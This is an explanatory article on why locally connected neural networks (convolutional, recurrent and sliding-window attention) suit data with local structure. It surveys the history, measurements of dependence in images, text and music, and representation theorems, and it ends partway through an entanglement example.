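# Locality as an inductive bias: why convolutional, recurrent and local-attention networks suit data with local structure

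## What local connectivity is and why it was thought to help

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable values. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a stack of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable values, called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The results are the inputs to the next layer. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, a long series of small changes meant to reduce the network's error on a set of examples.

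A network's designer usually decides before training which inputs each unit receives. In several very successful designs, each unit receives only inputs that lie close together, such as neighbouring pixels or adjacent words. This restriction is called architectural locality. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, count three families as local in this sense: convolutional networks, the classic design for images; recurrent networks, for years the most common choice for text and audio; and short-range versions of self-attention, the central operation of today's language models. They report that the success of these networks is usually attributed to the "local nature" of the data. If nearby pixels are the most closely related, a network that combines them first loses little by the restriction, and it should need fewer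 examples because there are fewer functions it could learn.

A built-in preference of this kind is called an inductive bias. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines it as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the observed data. Some such preference is unavoidable. Infinitely many curves pass through two measured points, for example, and a method that draws only straight lines will always choose the line. Such a method needs far fewer measurements if the true relationship is close to a line, but if it is a wave, the method will fit poorly however many points it is given. Battaglia and colleagues warn that a mismatched bias can likewise hurt a network's performance by imposing constraints that are too strong.

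### Three ways to wire a layer

In a fully connected network (FCN), every unit receives every output of the layer below. In a locally connected network (LCN), each unit has a position and receives only the small block of inputs around that position, called its patch. Each unit also has its own weights. A convolutional network (CNN) has the same connections as an LCN but uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. If one unit detects vertical edges in the top left corner, its counterparts detect vertical edges everywhere else.

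A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three values per pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. A first layer with 64 units at every pixel position has 65,536 units. This example leaves out the constants.

- Fully connected, each unit needs 3,072 weights, and the layer needs 65,536 × 3,072, or about 201 million.
- With local 3 by 3 patches, each unit reads 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers, and the layer needs 65,536 × 27, or about 1.77 million weights.
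- With the same patches and shared weights, only the 64 kinds of unit need weights of their own: 64 × 27 = 1,728.

The weight count drops from 201 million to 1.77 million because each unit reads only 27 numbers, and from 1.77 million to 1,728 because units share weights. The first drop does not depend on locality, since 27 inputs picked at random from all over the image would give the same count. Restricting each unit to a few inputs is called sparse connectivity, and locality is the special case in which those inputs are neighbours. If a local network beats a scattered one, the reason must therefore be some property of neighbouring inputs rather than the number of weights.

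$A_{ab}$ denotes the weights from position $a$ to position $b$. Sparse connectivity means that most of the $A_{ab}$ are zero. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) formulates locality for convolutional layers as the condition that $A_{ab}$ can be nonzero only if $a$ lies in the patch around $b$. Weight sharing means that $A_{ab}$ depends only on the displacement from $a$ to $b$. Neither locality nor weight sharing implies the other. An LCN is local but does not share weights. A convolution whose filter spans the whole image is not local, although it still shares weights.

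An FCN can copy an LCN or a CNN exactly by setting the weights outside each patch to zero and, for a CNN, making the remaining weights equal across positions. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) point out in *Kernels, Data & Physics* that the difference in efficiency must therefore come from the training algorithm and the architecture together. They explain it by a symmetry of the FCN. Nothing in an FCN marks which inputs are neighbours, so gradient descent from random starting weights does just as well if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way. A CNN trained on the scrambled images would do worse, because its patches would contain unrelated pixels.

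### How a local network reaches distant inputs

A network with local connections can still detect large features, because the region of the image that affects a unit grows with each layer. A unit in the second layer reads a 3 by 3 block of first-layer units, each of which reads its own 3 by 3 block of pixels, so a 5 by 5 region of the image can affect it. That region is the unit's receptive field. With 3 by 3 patches throughout, it is 2L + 1 pixels wide after L layers, so sixteen layers are enough for a unit in the middle of a 32-pixel-wide image to depend on all of it. Designers often make receptive fields grow faster by shrinking the grid between layers, for instance by averaging each 2 by 2 block into one value, so that one step on the grid spans two pixels. Locality makes the network combine nearby pixels first and distant ones only several layers later, after each has been summarized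 with its neighbors.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, the state, and at step $t$ it computes a new state from the old one and the current input: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, with the same function $f$ and the same weights at every step. Battaglia and colleagues attribute the network's locality to this chain, because each state depends directly only on the previous state and the current input. The receptive field is the entire past, so in principle any earlier input can affect the current state. But the first word of a passage can affect the state at the hundredth word only through 99 successive updates, and the state stays the same size as more words are read.

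Self-attention works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or pieces of an image. The network replaces each token's value with a weighted average of token values, computing the weights afresh from the tokens' contents. In full self-attention, the average can include tokens at any distance, though in a language model it includes only the token itself and earlier ones. Sliding-window attention restricts the average to a fixed number of recent or neighbouring tokens, using a mask that sets all other weights to zero. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) treats masking in general as a way to impose a graph of permitted connections, and a window is one such graph. Stacking layers extends the reach here too. If each average covers a token and the 511 before it, twelve layers can carry information from 12 × 511 = 6,132 tokens back.

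| Network | What a unit reads directly | Same weights at every position? |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | Everything in the layer below | No |
| LCN | Its patch | No |
| CNN | Its patch | Yes |
| Recurrent network | The current input and the previous state | Yes |
| Sliding-window attention | Tokens inside the window | Yes |
| Full self-attention | Every permitted token | Yes |

The table includes full self-attention because it has sharing without locality, the reverse of an LCN. This difference matters when interpreting experiments. Replacing a CNN with an FCN removes both locality and sharing, whereas replacing it with full self-attention removes locality but keeps a form of sharing (though many other things also change).

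### From the cat's visual cortex to the digit reader

LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, trace local wiring back to the Perceptron, a trainable network from the early 1960s, and note that it nearly coincided with a discovery in neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetized cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field where a stimulus can influence the cell's firing. They classed 233 cells as "simple". A simple cell's field is divided into side-by-side regions where light either excites or suppresses the cell, so the cell typically responds best to a slit or edge at a specific angle and position. The other 70 cells were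 "complex", and their responses depended less on position. One responded to a horizontal slit at almost any height within a field three degrees across.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned this picture into a computer model with alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". Each S-cell detects a feature in a small area, and each C-cell responds when at least one of a group of S-cells for the same feature does. All the cells in one plane have the same pattern of input connections, each centered on a different position. Receptive fields grow with depth until those in the last layer cover the whole input. Fukushima wanted the model to recognize patterns regardless of their position, which most earlier models could not do. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses develop in this coordinated way.

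The argument about learning developed at Bell Labs in the late 1980s. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) describes simulations of the contiguity problem, in which a network classifies strings of bits by how many unbroken runs of ones they contain. Restricting the receptive fields of the intermediate units systematically improved generalization to strings outside the training set. However, the problem suits local wiring unusually well. A run ends where a one is followed by a zero or by the end of the string, so counting runs only requires comparing adjacent bits.

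Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, applied the reasoning to zip codes from the US mail. They wrote that an FCN powerful enough for the task would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize ...". They restricted their network in two ways. They made the early connections local because detecting and combining local features has known advantages for recognizing shapes, and they shared weights because a detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. The 2,304 units of the first layer shared 104 adjustable values. The whole network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 free parameters, of which 1,930 were in the final, fully connected layer. It misread 3.4% of 2,707 test digits. Le Cun and colleagues report no FCN trained on the same digits, so the result does not show which restriction mattered.

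A smaller experiment by Le Cun from the same year comes closer to an answer; Le Cun and colleagues cite it as showing that architecture strongly influences generalization. The networks were trained on 320 tiny images of digits and tested on 160 others. An FCN with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) got 87.0% right, and an LCN with two got 88.5%. Sharing weights in the first of those two layers raised the score to 94.0%, and sharing in both raised it to 98.4%. Local wiring therefore added only two or three correct test images, and weight sharing accounted for most of the improvement. But the data favored weight sharing, because Le Cun had made the 480 images from 120 drawings by copying each at four horizontal positions, and a detector with the same weights everywhere can handle exactly that variation.

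### The conventional account as an argument

Spelled out, the case for local networks has four premises:

1. Natural data have mostly local dependence: nearby inputs tell more about each other than distant ones do.
2. The answers people want from such data are mostly local targets, which one can compute from small neighbourhoods or from simple combinations of them.
3. A network restricted to local combinations can still express those answers.
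4. The restriction lowers sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error.

Published arguments for local connectivity tend to rely on one premise and leave the others unstated. Battaglia and colleagues focus on the inputs, saying that convolution suits natural images because covariance is high within small neighbourhoods and diminishes with distance. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, focus on the task, saying that in vision, local signals that can appear anywhere determine the output.

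Either of these claims can be true without the other. If the task is to decide whether two ordinary photographs placed side by side are identical, each pixel still depends on its neighbours, but no simple combination of small neighbourhoods gives the answer. Conversely, Lahoti and colleagues describe a task from earlier theoretical work in which the input values are independent random noise, so neighbouring values carry no information about each other, but the label still depends on adjacent pairs. The label is the product of two sums, one for each half of the input, and each sum adds up the differences of the squares within the pairs in that half.

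Strictly, then, the argument requires local targets. Local dependence between inputs supports it indirectly. If neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, small patches are likely to contain meaningful parts. In a language model, the distinction between inputs and targets nearly disappears because the target is the next token, which is itself part of the data. If each token depends mostly on the tokens just before it, the target is local too.

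A deep local network may be unable to express a function even when its receptive field covers the whole image. In the copied-halves task, the network must carry the whole left half intact to the layer where the halves meet, and layers of ordinary width may not have room for it. Having few weights also does not establish that a network has low sample complexity. Lahoti and colleagues object that several earlier analyses proved only how many examples are enough for a CNN, without proving that an FCN needs more on the same task.

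Weight sharing assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs, which is a separate assumption from locality. Locality might work well for passport photographs cropped so that the eyes always fall in the same place, but weight sharing might help much less. Text is closer to the opposite case, because a phrase means much the same at the start of a page as at the end, but a pronoun may refer to a name several paragraphs back.

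A rival explanation for the popularity of local networks is that they need less computation. This would be a reason to use them even if they didn't reduce the number of training examples needed. In the worked example, the fully connected layer performs 201 million multiplications per image, while each local layer performs 1.77 million. Sharing weights saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. *Grid-to-Graph* notes that computation grows in proportion to the number of positions for a convolutional layer, and with the square of that number when every position takes input from every other.

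Each premise needs its own evidence. Local dependence can be measured by computing how quickly correlation, or a more general measure of dependence, falls with distance in photographs, recordings and text. Experimenters can test whether answers are local by showing a classifier only small patches, or by shuffling the patches, and measuring how much accuracy remains. Whether a local network can express the answers is mainly established by theorems. Sample complexity can also be studied with theorems, as well as with simplified models in which the error can be calculated for any number of examples, and with direct comparisons of networks trained on the same data. Those comparisons need to include an LCN, because a gap between an FCN and a CNN could come from either locality or sharing. They also need training sets of very different sizes. If locality helps by reducing the number of examples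 needed, its advantage should shrink as examples become plentiful, and a network without it should eventually catch up.

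## Measurements of the data: how local are images, sound and text?

The first premise of the conventional account is that nearby inputs carry more information about each other than distant ones. This premise concerns only the data, so one can test it by measuring dependence between inputs in unlabeled photographs, recordings or texts.

The simplest measure is correlation: how consistently two numbers are above or below their averages together. It catches only straight-line relationships, and it makes no sense for letters, which nobody can multiply. Mutual information has neither limitation. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$ it is

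$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H$, the entropy, is the average number of bits needed to specify a value. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, specifying both costs as much as specifying each separately, and the mutual information is zero. If $Y$ is a copy of $X$, the second value costs nothing extra and the mutual information is all of $H(X)$. $X$ and $Y$ can be single pixels or letters, but also whole regions of an image or halves of a book.

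### Pixels in photographs

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, analysed 70 photographs of woodland in New Jersey. They split each picture into waves of brightness and measured the power at each spatial frequency $k$ (the number of cycles per degree of visual angle). Images with independent pixels would have equal power at every frequency. In the woodland images, power fell as $1/k^{2-\eta}$ with $\eta = 0.19 \pm 0.01$, over about two and a half powers of ten. This power law has no characteristic scale, so doubling the frequency always divides the power by about 3.5. They considered this reasonable because the scenes contain objects at all distances, so no angular size should stand out.

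Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, looked at the same woods pixel by pixel. The mutual information between two pixels also fell as a power of the distance between them, although the correlation coefficient switched to a faster, exponential decline beyond about 20 pixels. Ruderman also measured how well a pixel can be predicted from its neighbours, which bears more directly on local networks. Using one vertical neighbour left nearly 70% of the error of a guess made with no information. Using all eight neighbours cut this to about 50%, and adding the next-nearest pixels only cut it to 45%. The eight-neighbour prediction was a weighted sum, so a more sophisticated method might extract more from the wider surroundings. In an earlier experiment that Ruderman describes, people guessed missing pixels with the whole picture in view, and Kersten estimated from their guesses that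 the rest of an image determines 65% of a pixel's entropy. A single neighbour accounts for about 10%.

The exponent varies considerably with the type of picture. Ruderman found $\eta \approx -0.3$ for beach scenes, which makes the power fall as $k^{-2.3}$. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (Randono, 2025) reports roughly $k^{-3}$ for STL-10, a set of photographs of animals, vehicles and other subjects. A steeper spectrum means smoother pictures with larger uniform areas. In STL-10, too, covariance was highest between adjacent pixels and fell with distance in every direction.

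### What a power-law tail means

A dependence that shrinks exponentially with distance $d$, such as $e^{-d/6}$, becomes about three million times weaker between distances of 10 and 100, while one that shrinks as $1/d$ becomes ten times weaker. A window a few dozen inputs wide captures nearly all of the exponential dependence. With a power law, a near input is still more informative than a distant one, but no finite window captures all of the dependence.

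The share of mutual information that falls outside a local window depends on how quickly the information decays with distance, because distant inputs outnumber near ones. If mutual information along a line falls as $d^{-2}$, the ten nearest inputs on one side account for 94% of the total over all distances. For letters in English text, Ruderman cites a measurement by Ebeling and Pöschel of $d^{-0.37}$, up to distances of about 100 letters. With that decay, the ten nearest letters account for only about a fifth of the total over 100. So most of the total may come from distant inputs even though the strongest individual links are short-range.

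Such sums overcount, however, because a distant letter may only repeat information that nearer letters already gave. Distant terms can matter even when nothing is counted twice. For example, *Differential Entropy Rate Characterisations of Long Range Dependent Processes* (2021) proves that in stationary Gaussian processes with long-range dependence, the mutual information between past and future is infinite.

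A local network suits data in which distant inputs add little once the near ones are known. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*. They take a small region $A$, a surrounding ring $B$ of width $r$, and everything beyond it, $C$, and compute the mutual information between $A$ and $C$ given $B$. If it falls as $e^{-r/\xi}$, they call $\xi$ the Markov length. A window several times wider than $\xi$ then loses very little information, even if $A$ and $C$ are strongly correlated. When they added increasing amounts of noise to MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), long-range conditional dependence appeared around an intermediate noise level.

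### Blocks and their surroundings

Another test, borrowed from quantum physics, measures the mutual information between a square block of side $L$ and the rest of the image. If the block depends on its surroundings only through the pixels along its edge, the mutual information should grow in proportion to $L$, which physicists call a boundary law or area law. If every pixel depends equally on every other, it should grow at first as $L^2$, a volume law.

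Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*, first tested their estimator on artificial images for which they could calculate the right answer. When each value had direct links only to its four neighbours, the curve was a straight line. When they moved the values to random places on the grid, each value kept its four direct links, but the curve followed a volume law. The measurement therefore detects locality, not just sparse dependence.

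The curve for 700,000 greyscale Tiny Images photographs, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, was noisy but moderately straight for block sides up to about 18. The shape of the MNIST curve was ambiguous. As a check, Convy and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each dataset and calculated the Gaussian's mutual information exactly. The resulting Tiny Images line was almost perfectly straight, but its values were about five times higher than the estimates, and even the Gaussian values were probably too low. The shape of the curve is therefore much better established than its height.

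Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, did find a boundary law for MNIST, after shifting the digits at random to offset the blank margins. Results were mixed for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Central blocks still gave a straight line, but when Lu and colleagues cut the images into a top and a bottom part, the mutual information never reached a plateau. A boundary law predicts a plateau because the cut is equally long wherever it falls. Some of the dependence in these images apparently extends well beyond the boundary.

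### Letters, words and passages

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured mutual information between pairs of characters in 100 MB of Wikipedia, 114 MB of French text and 27 MB of articles from slate.com. In all three, the mutual information fell roughly as a power of the distance between the characters.

They also proved that this rules out a Markov process as the source, where each symbol depends only on the one before. Each step in such a process multiplies the surviving influence by a factor $\lambda$ smaller than one, so mutual information falls exponentially with distance $d$, as $\lambda^{2d}$. It falls more slowly if the text grows as a tree, with each symbol repeatedly replaced by $q$ new ones. Two symbols at distance $d$ then typically have a common ancestor about $\log_q d$ generations back, so the path between them has only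 about $2\log_q d$ steps. Influence still shrinks by a constant factor per step, but because the number of steps grows logarithmically with distance, mutual information falls as a power law. Long-range dependence is therefore compatible with a structure built from small local groups, which is also how a deep local network combines its inputs.

The measurement is open to doubt. Lin and Tegmark note that the long-range part of the curve seems to be dominated by poems in the French text and by markup code in Wikipedia. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputes the power law because, in its data, mutual information between characters fell exponentially and almost levelled off after about ten characters. It still accepts, based on other methods, that text has long-range correlation.

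The information shared by pairs of characters may be the wrong thing to measure. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, give the example of a text in which every token is the same. Tokens at any distance share all their information, which looks like extreme long-range dependence, yet the previous token is enough to predict the next. They instead measured how much information one part of a passage carries about the rest, using the increase in the probability a large language model assigns to the second part when it is given the first. On Wikipedia and a collection of books from before 1919, this information grew as $L^\beta$, where $L$ is the passage length. When the two parts were unequal in length, the fitted $\beta$ ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and Chen and colleagues argue that the true value is probably higher. Earlier estimates range from 0.5, on strings of up to 100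 characters, to 0.95, from compressing millions of tokens.

One of those earlier estimates, 0.82, comes from Lu and colleagues, who used Wikipedia passages of up to 200 words. They found the curve close to the one expected if every word depended equally on every other. Chen and colleagues object that the estimator is badly biased. Its estimate of the information that a 50-word passage carries about the next 50 words was higher than its estimate for the next 150, which is impossible because the next 150 words include the next 50.

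In all these estimates, the shared information keeps growing as the passage gets longer. If it were proportional to the size of the boundary between the two parts, it would level off, because in a line of text that boundary is a single point. With $\beta = 0.8$, a passage ten times as long has about six times as much shared information. By this measure text is clearly less local than photographs. Chen and colleagues prove that to capture all of this dependence, a model's memory of the past must grow at least as fast as $L^\beta$. A recurrent network does not meet this condition, because its state has a fixed size.

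Even when correlations have a long tail, distant tokens may add little to any single prediction. One can check this by measuring how much the entropy of the next token, given the last $n$ tokens, falls as $n$ grows. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) combined this curve with the decay of correlations between tokens in TinyStories and WikiText. From these two statistics alone, with no adjustable parameters, they predicted how quickly language models improve with more training data. The predictions closely matched the results for models they trained from scratch, which suggests that the decay of dependence affects how many examples a model needs.

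Grammar provides more direct evidence of locality. Linguists draw a dependency link between two words when one grammatically depends on the other, as an object does on its verb. *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021) quotes Smith and Eisner's finding that 95% of links cover at most four words in English, Bulgarian and Portuguese, five in German and Turkish, and six in Mandarin. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026), a study of 122 languages, calls the tendency to keep linked words close one of the best-supported universals in quantitative linguistics. It also notes that averages mix very different links. A determiner such as "the" has to stand next to its noun, whereas a subject can be arbitrarily far from its verb. Dependency links stay within a sentence, so these counts leave out references between sentences.

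### Music

Measurements of music give similar results, but with less agreement about the form of the decay. According to *Dynamical systems theory for music dynamics*, Voss and Clarke found that fluctuations in loudness and pitch have a $1/f$ spectrum below 10 Hz, though a later critic questioned the result for pitch. *Variance fluctuations in nonstationary time series* also reports an exponent of about 1 for the sound signal and finds that loudness fluctuations differ by genre. *Dynamic Synchronization and Resonance as a Universal Origin of 1/f Fluctuations* (2025) fits a power index of −0.98 to a recording. In a $1/f$ spectrum, changes that take 10 to 100 seconds have as much power as those that take 1 to 10 seconds, so a window of a few seconds misses much of the variation.

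The evidence from written music is less clear. Lin and Tegmark saw a rough power law in a Bach partita, but the piece has only 5,727 notes. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) finds that mutual information between notes declines with distance in works by Mozart, Haydn, Beethoven and Schubert, and fits the decline with an exponential. Its curves for the sonatas cover only distances of one to ten notes, so they reveal little about the decline at longer distances. These results may not carry over to speech. Alexander and colleagues measured a related quantity, entanglement, in both audio and images, in connection with a theorem about which data local networks can fit.

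### The same data with different labels

Inputs can have local dependence without a local target, and vice versa, so measurements of the inputs alone can mislead. Suppose each pixel in a 32 by 32 image is black or white by a separate coin toss, and the label records whether the central 3 by 3 patch contains more white than black. Any two non-overlapping regions have zero mutual information, but assuming that the label depends on some 3 by 3 patch still narrows a learner's search. There are 900 such patches, compared with about $3 \times 10^{21}$ sets of nine pixels.

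Blurring random noise over a few pixels produces images that are smooth but have independent opposite corners. Suppose each image is labelled by whether its top left and bottom right corners are on the same side of mid-grey. The images are more local than photographs by any of these measurements, because pixels farther apart than the width of the blur are independent. But no small patch, including either corner, predicts the label better than chance, so adding up separate predictions from patches cannot work. A deep CNN could still compute the label, but its architecture would not help it learn that the label depends on those two corners.

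None of the formulas includes the label. Changing the prediction task for the 700,000 Tiny Images would therefore leave every curve unchanged, even if the old target depended on small patches and the new one on the whole image. The measurements support the first premise, about the data, well for photographs, but dependence in text and music has a heavy tail. They cannot establish the second premise, about targets. Next-token prediction is a partial exception, because the fall in entropy with longer context directly measures how much a window of a given length misses.

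## Theorems on representation: which data a local network can fit

The third premise of the conventional account is that a network restricted to local combinations can still express the answers people want. Measurements of photographs and text cannot settle this, because it also depends on the network. Several theorems establish whether suitable weights exist for a network of a given size, but not whether training finds them or how many examples it needs.

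### Functions built as a tree

Given enough units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of $n$ inputs as closely as one likes. The number of units is usually hopeless, however, because it grows exponentially with $n$. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, described a class of functions for which deep networks avoid this growth. One with eight inputs combines them in pairs, and then combines the results in pairs until a single value is left:

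$$a = g_1(x_1,x_2),\quad b = g_2(x_3,x_4),\quad c = g_3(x_5,x_6),\quad d = g_4(x_7,x_8),$$

$$f = g_7\big(g_5(a,b),\; g_6(c,d)\big).$$

The target function consists of seven functions of two variables, arranged like the matches in a knockout tournament. A deep network with the same arrangement has a small group of units for each of the seven.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the unit counts. Suppose the error must stay below $\epsilon$ for every input, and the functions have $m$ bounded derivatives (a larger $m$ means a smoother function). Then, leaving out constants, the guarantee takes

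- $\epsilon^{-n/m}$ units in a shallow network, and
- $(n-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/m}$ units in a deep network with the matching tree.

For $m = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, eight inputs require 10,000 units in the shallow network and 70 in the deep one. With 32 inputs, the shallow network requires $10^{16}$ units and the deep one 310.

The proof applies the shallow result to each two-variable function separately, at a cost of $\epsilon^{-2/m}$ units, and then checks that the errors don't blow up on the way to the top. If the approximation of each function is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the error $e_k$ after $k$ levels of the tree satisfies

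$$e_k \le \epsilon + c\,e_{k-1}.$$

The first term is the error that the approximation at level $k$ adds, and the second comes from small errors in the values it receives from the level below. The second term stays small because the functions are smooth, and $c$ depends only on how steeply they can change. Poggio and colleagues prove a similar result for the ReLU, the standard nonlinear function in current networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For functions whose slope is at most $L$, the counts are $(L/\epsilon)^n$ and $(n-1)(L/\epsilon)^2$.

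Poggio and colleagues conclude that the exponential advantage of convolutional networks can come from locality at each level and is not due to weight sharing. The formulas support this. Weight sharing makes all the functions at one level of the tree identical, so a tree with 32 inputs has 5 different functions to represent rather than 31. This saving is useful but very small compared with the drop from $10^{16}$ to 310 due to locality.

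Poggio and colleagues also trained a five-layer CNN, an LCN with the same 3 by 3 patches, and FCNs with two and five layers on CIFAR-10. Both local networks clearly beat both FCNs. This contrasts with Le Cun's 1989 experiment on 480 digit images, where weight sharing accounted for most of the improvement. One possible reason is that Poggio and colleagues trained all their networks on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Shifting puts each feature in many positions, so an LCN can learn the same detector in several places without weight sharing.

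Poggio and colleagues, however, use "locality" to mean only that each constituent function has few inputs, which is sparse connectivity in the sense used here. The proof does not require $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be neighbours. A function that pairs $x_1$ with $x_5$ and $x_2$ with $x_6$ is just as easy to represent, provided the network's tree pairs them too. *Position* (2025) more accurately calls functions made of a moderate number of pieces with a few inputs each "compositionally sparse", and restates a theorem that every efficiently computable function has this property. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs.

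Compositional sparsity cannot explain why local networks suit photographs in particular, because nearly every useful function has it. If one scrambles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the function that maps each image to its object label is still compositionally sparse. It has the same number of pieces, and only the positions of their inputs have changed. CNNs nevertheless do much worse on scrambled images.

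The comparison is also between deep and shallow networks, not between local and fully connected ones. Poggio and colleagues point out that the network's connections only have to include those of the function's tree. A large enough deep FCN includes them, so it can represent the same functions. The shallow count is a worst case over all smooth functions of $n$ inputs, most of which have no tree structure. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved that shallow networks must do badly on some tree-structured functions, such as a polynomial raised to the 1,024th power. They cite proofs for other examples, including one by Telgarsky in which shallow networks need exponentially many units.

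Mhaskar and colleagues argue that the functions people care about have a suitable tree, because algorithms for images and text have to work at different sizes and positions, which requires repeatedly combining small parts. They don't expect deep convolutional networks to have any advantage on functions without such structure. More recently, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) went beyond representation in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*. They prove bounds on prediction error, for binary trees among other structures, when the overall size of the network's weights is limited.

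### Pooling order and separation rank

Testing whether it matters that a network combines neighbours first requires comparing networks that combine equally many inputs in different orders. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, made this comparison for a simplified CNN that they could analyse exactly. The network first computes $M$ numbers from each patch. Each later layer forms weighted sums of the numbers at each position and then pools, merging each group of four positions into one. It pools by multiplying the four values together, whereas an ordinary CNN takes the maximum or average of each group. These layers repeat until a single position is left.

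Cohen and Shashua measure how strongly such a network can relate two sets of inputs, $I$ and $J$, by the separation rank. This is the smallest number $R$ for which the network's output $h$ can be written as

$$h(x) = \sum_{\nu=1}^{R} g_\nu(x_I)\, g'_\nu(x_J).$$

The product $x_1 x_2$ has separation rank 1 when $x_1$ is on one side and $x_2$ on the other. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has rank 2, because it takes two terms, $x_1 \cdot 1$ and $1 \cdot x_2$. If $h$ is a probability density, rank 1 means that the two sides are independent.

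The maximum rank depends on how the split relates to the pooling groups. Suppose a network with $M = 2$ and 128 channels per layer (a channel is one of the numbers that a layer computes at each position) takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels and pools in squares of 2 by 2.

If $I$ contains the white squares of a checkerboard and $J$ the black ones, each of the 256 first pooling groups contains squares from both sets. Multiplying functions of separate groups multiplies their ranks, and each group can contribute a factor of at least 2, so the rank can reach at least $2^{256}$.

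If $I$ is the top half of the image and $J$ the bottom half, the network combines them only in the last pooling step. By then it has reduced each half to 128 numbers. The output is a sum over 128 channels of a function of the top half times a function of the bottom half, so the rank cannot exceed 128. Each added channel raises this limit by one.

Cohen and Shashua prove that almost every setting of the weights reaches the maximum rank for a given split, so these limits describe typical networks. A shallow version of the network has the same maximum rank for every split of the same size, and its rank never exceeds its number of channels. The analysis applies with or without weight sharing.

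Changing which pixels are pooled together changes the network's inductive bias. If the network first merges each pixel with its mirror images across the vertical and horizontal midlines, it needs fewer units to model dependence between the two halves of an image, but more to model dependence across many fine-grained splits. This "mirror" network has the same number of connections as the one with square pooling, so comparing the two separates the effect of locality from that of sparse connectivity.

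To test the prediction, Cohen and Shashua generated images of random blobs with holes and set two tasks. The first was to tell whether a blob was nearly closed or full of gaps, which depends on neighbouring pixels, and the second was to tell whether its left and right sides matched. Each task had 20,000 training images and 4,000 test images. Square pooling was clearly better at detecting gaps, and mirror pooling at detecting symmetry. The same pattern appeared when they switched to ReLU units with average or maximum pooling, which the theorem does not cover. Even with 4,096 channels, the shallow network reached about 62% accuracy on gaps and 77% on symmetry, lower than the deep network achieved with the wrong pooling for the task.

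Both tasks used the same kind of images, so their inputs had the same local dependence, and the target determined which network was better. Combining neighbours first was a disadvantage on the symmetry task.

### Entanglement and the binary-tree network

Cohen and Shashua characterize functions that a network can compute. Alexander and colleagues took the further step of characterizing data that a network can fit. Their network is a binary tree over $N$ positions, where $N$ is a power of two. Each node receives two lists of $R$ numbers, $u$ and $v$, and produces a new list whose $k$-th entry is

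$$\sum_{i,j} w_{kij}\, u_i v_j.$$

$R$ is the width of the network. Every node has its own weights, so the network is an LCN. Its output is again a polynomial because its nodes only multiply and add.

Suppose each position holds one of two values, represented by the lists $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The network then defines a table of $2^N$ scores, one for each possible input. Mathematicians call a table with $N$ indices a tensor, and call a network of this kind a tensor network. The question is which tables a tree of width $R$ can reproduce.

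The rest of the network receives only a node's $R$ numbers about the block of positions below that node, such as positions 1 to 4 out of 8. A canonical partition separates one such block from all the other positions. With eight positions, the blocks are the two halves, the four adjacent pairs and the eight single positions. Positions 4 and 5 are neighbours, but they belong to different halves, so the network combines information from them only at the top of the tree.

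For each canonical partition, one can rewrite the table as a matrix with a row for every pattern inside the block and a column for every pattern outside it. Any matrix is a weighted sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. The weights in the standard decomposition of this kind are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. Entanglement is the entropy of their squares after scaling them to add up to one:

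$$\rho_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \rho_i \ln \rho_i.$$

Entanglement is zero if there is only one non-zero singular value, and $\ln K$ if there are $K$ equal ones. Separation rank counts every non-zero singular value equally, but very small ones add little to entanglement.

Four positions are enough to show why order matters. Suppose they form two pairs, and the positions in each pair always have the same value. The table contains 1 for every pattern that satisfies this rule and 0 for the others.

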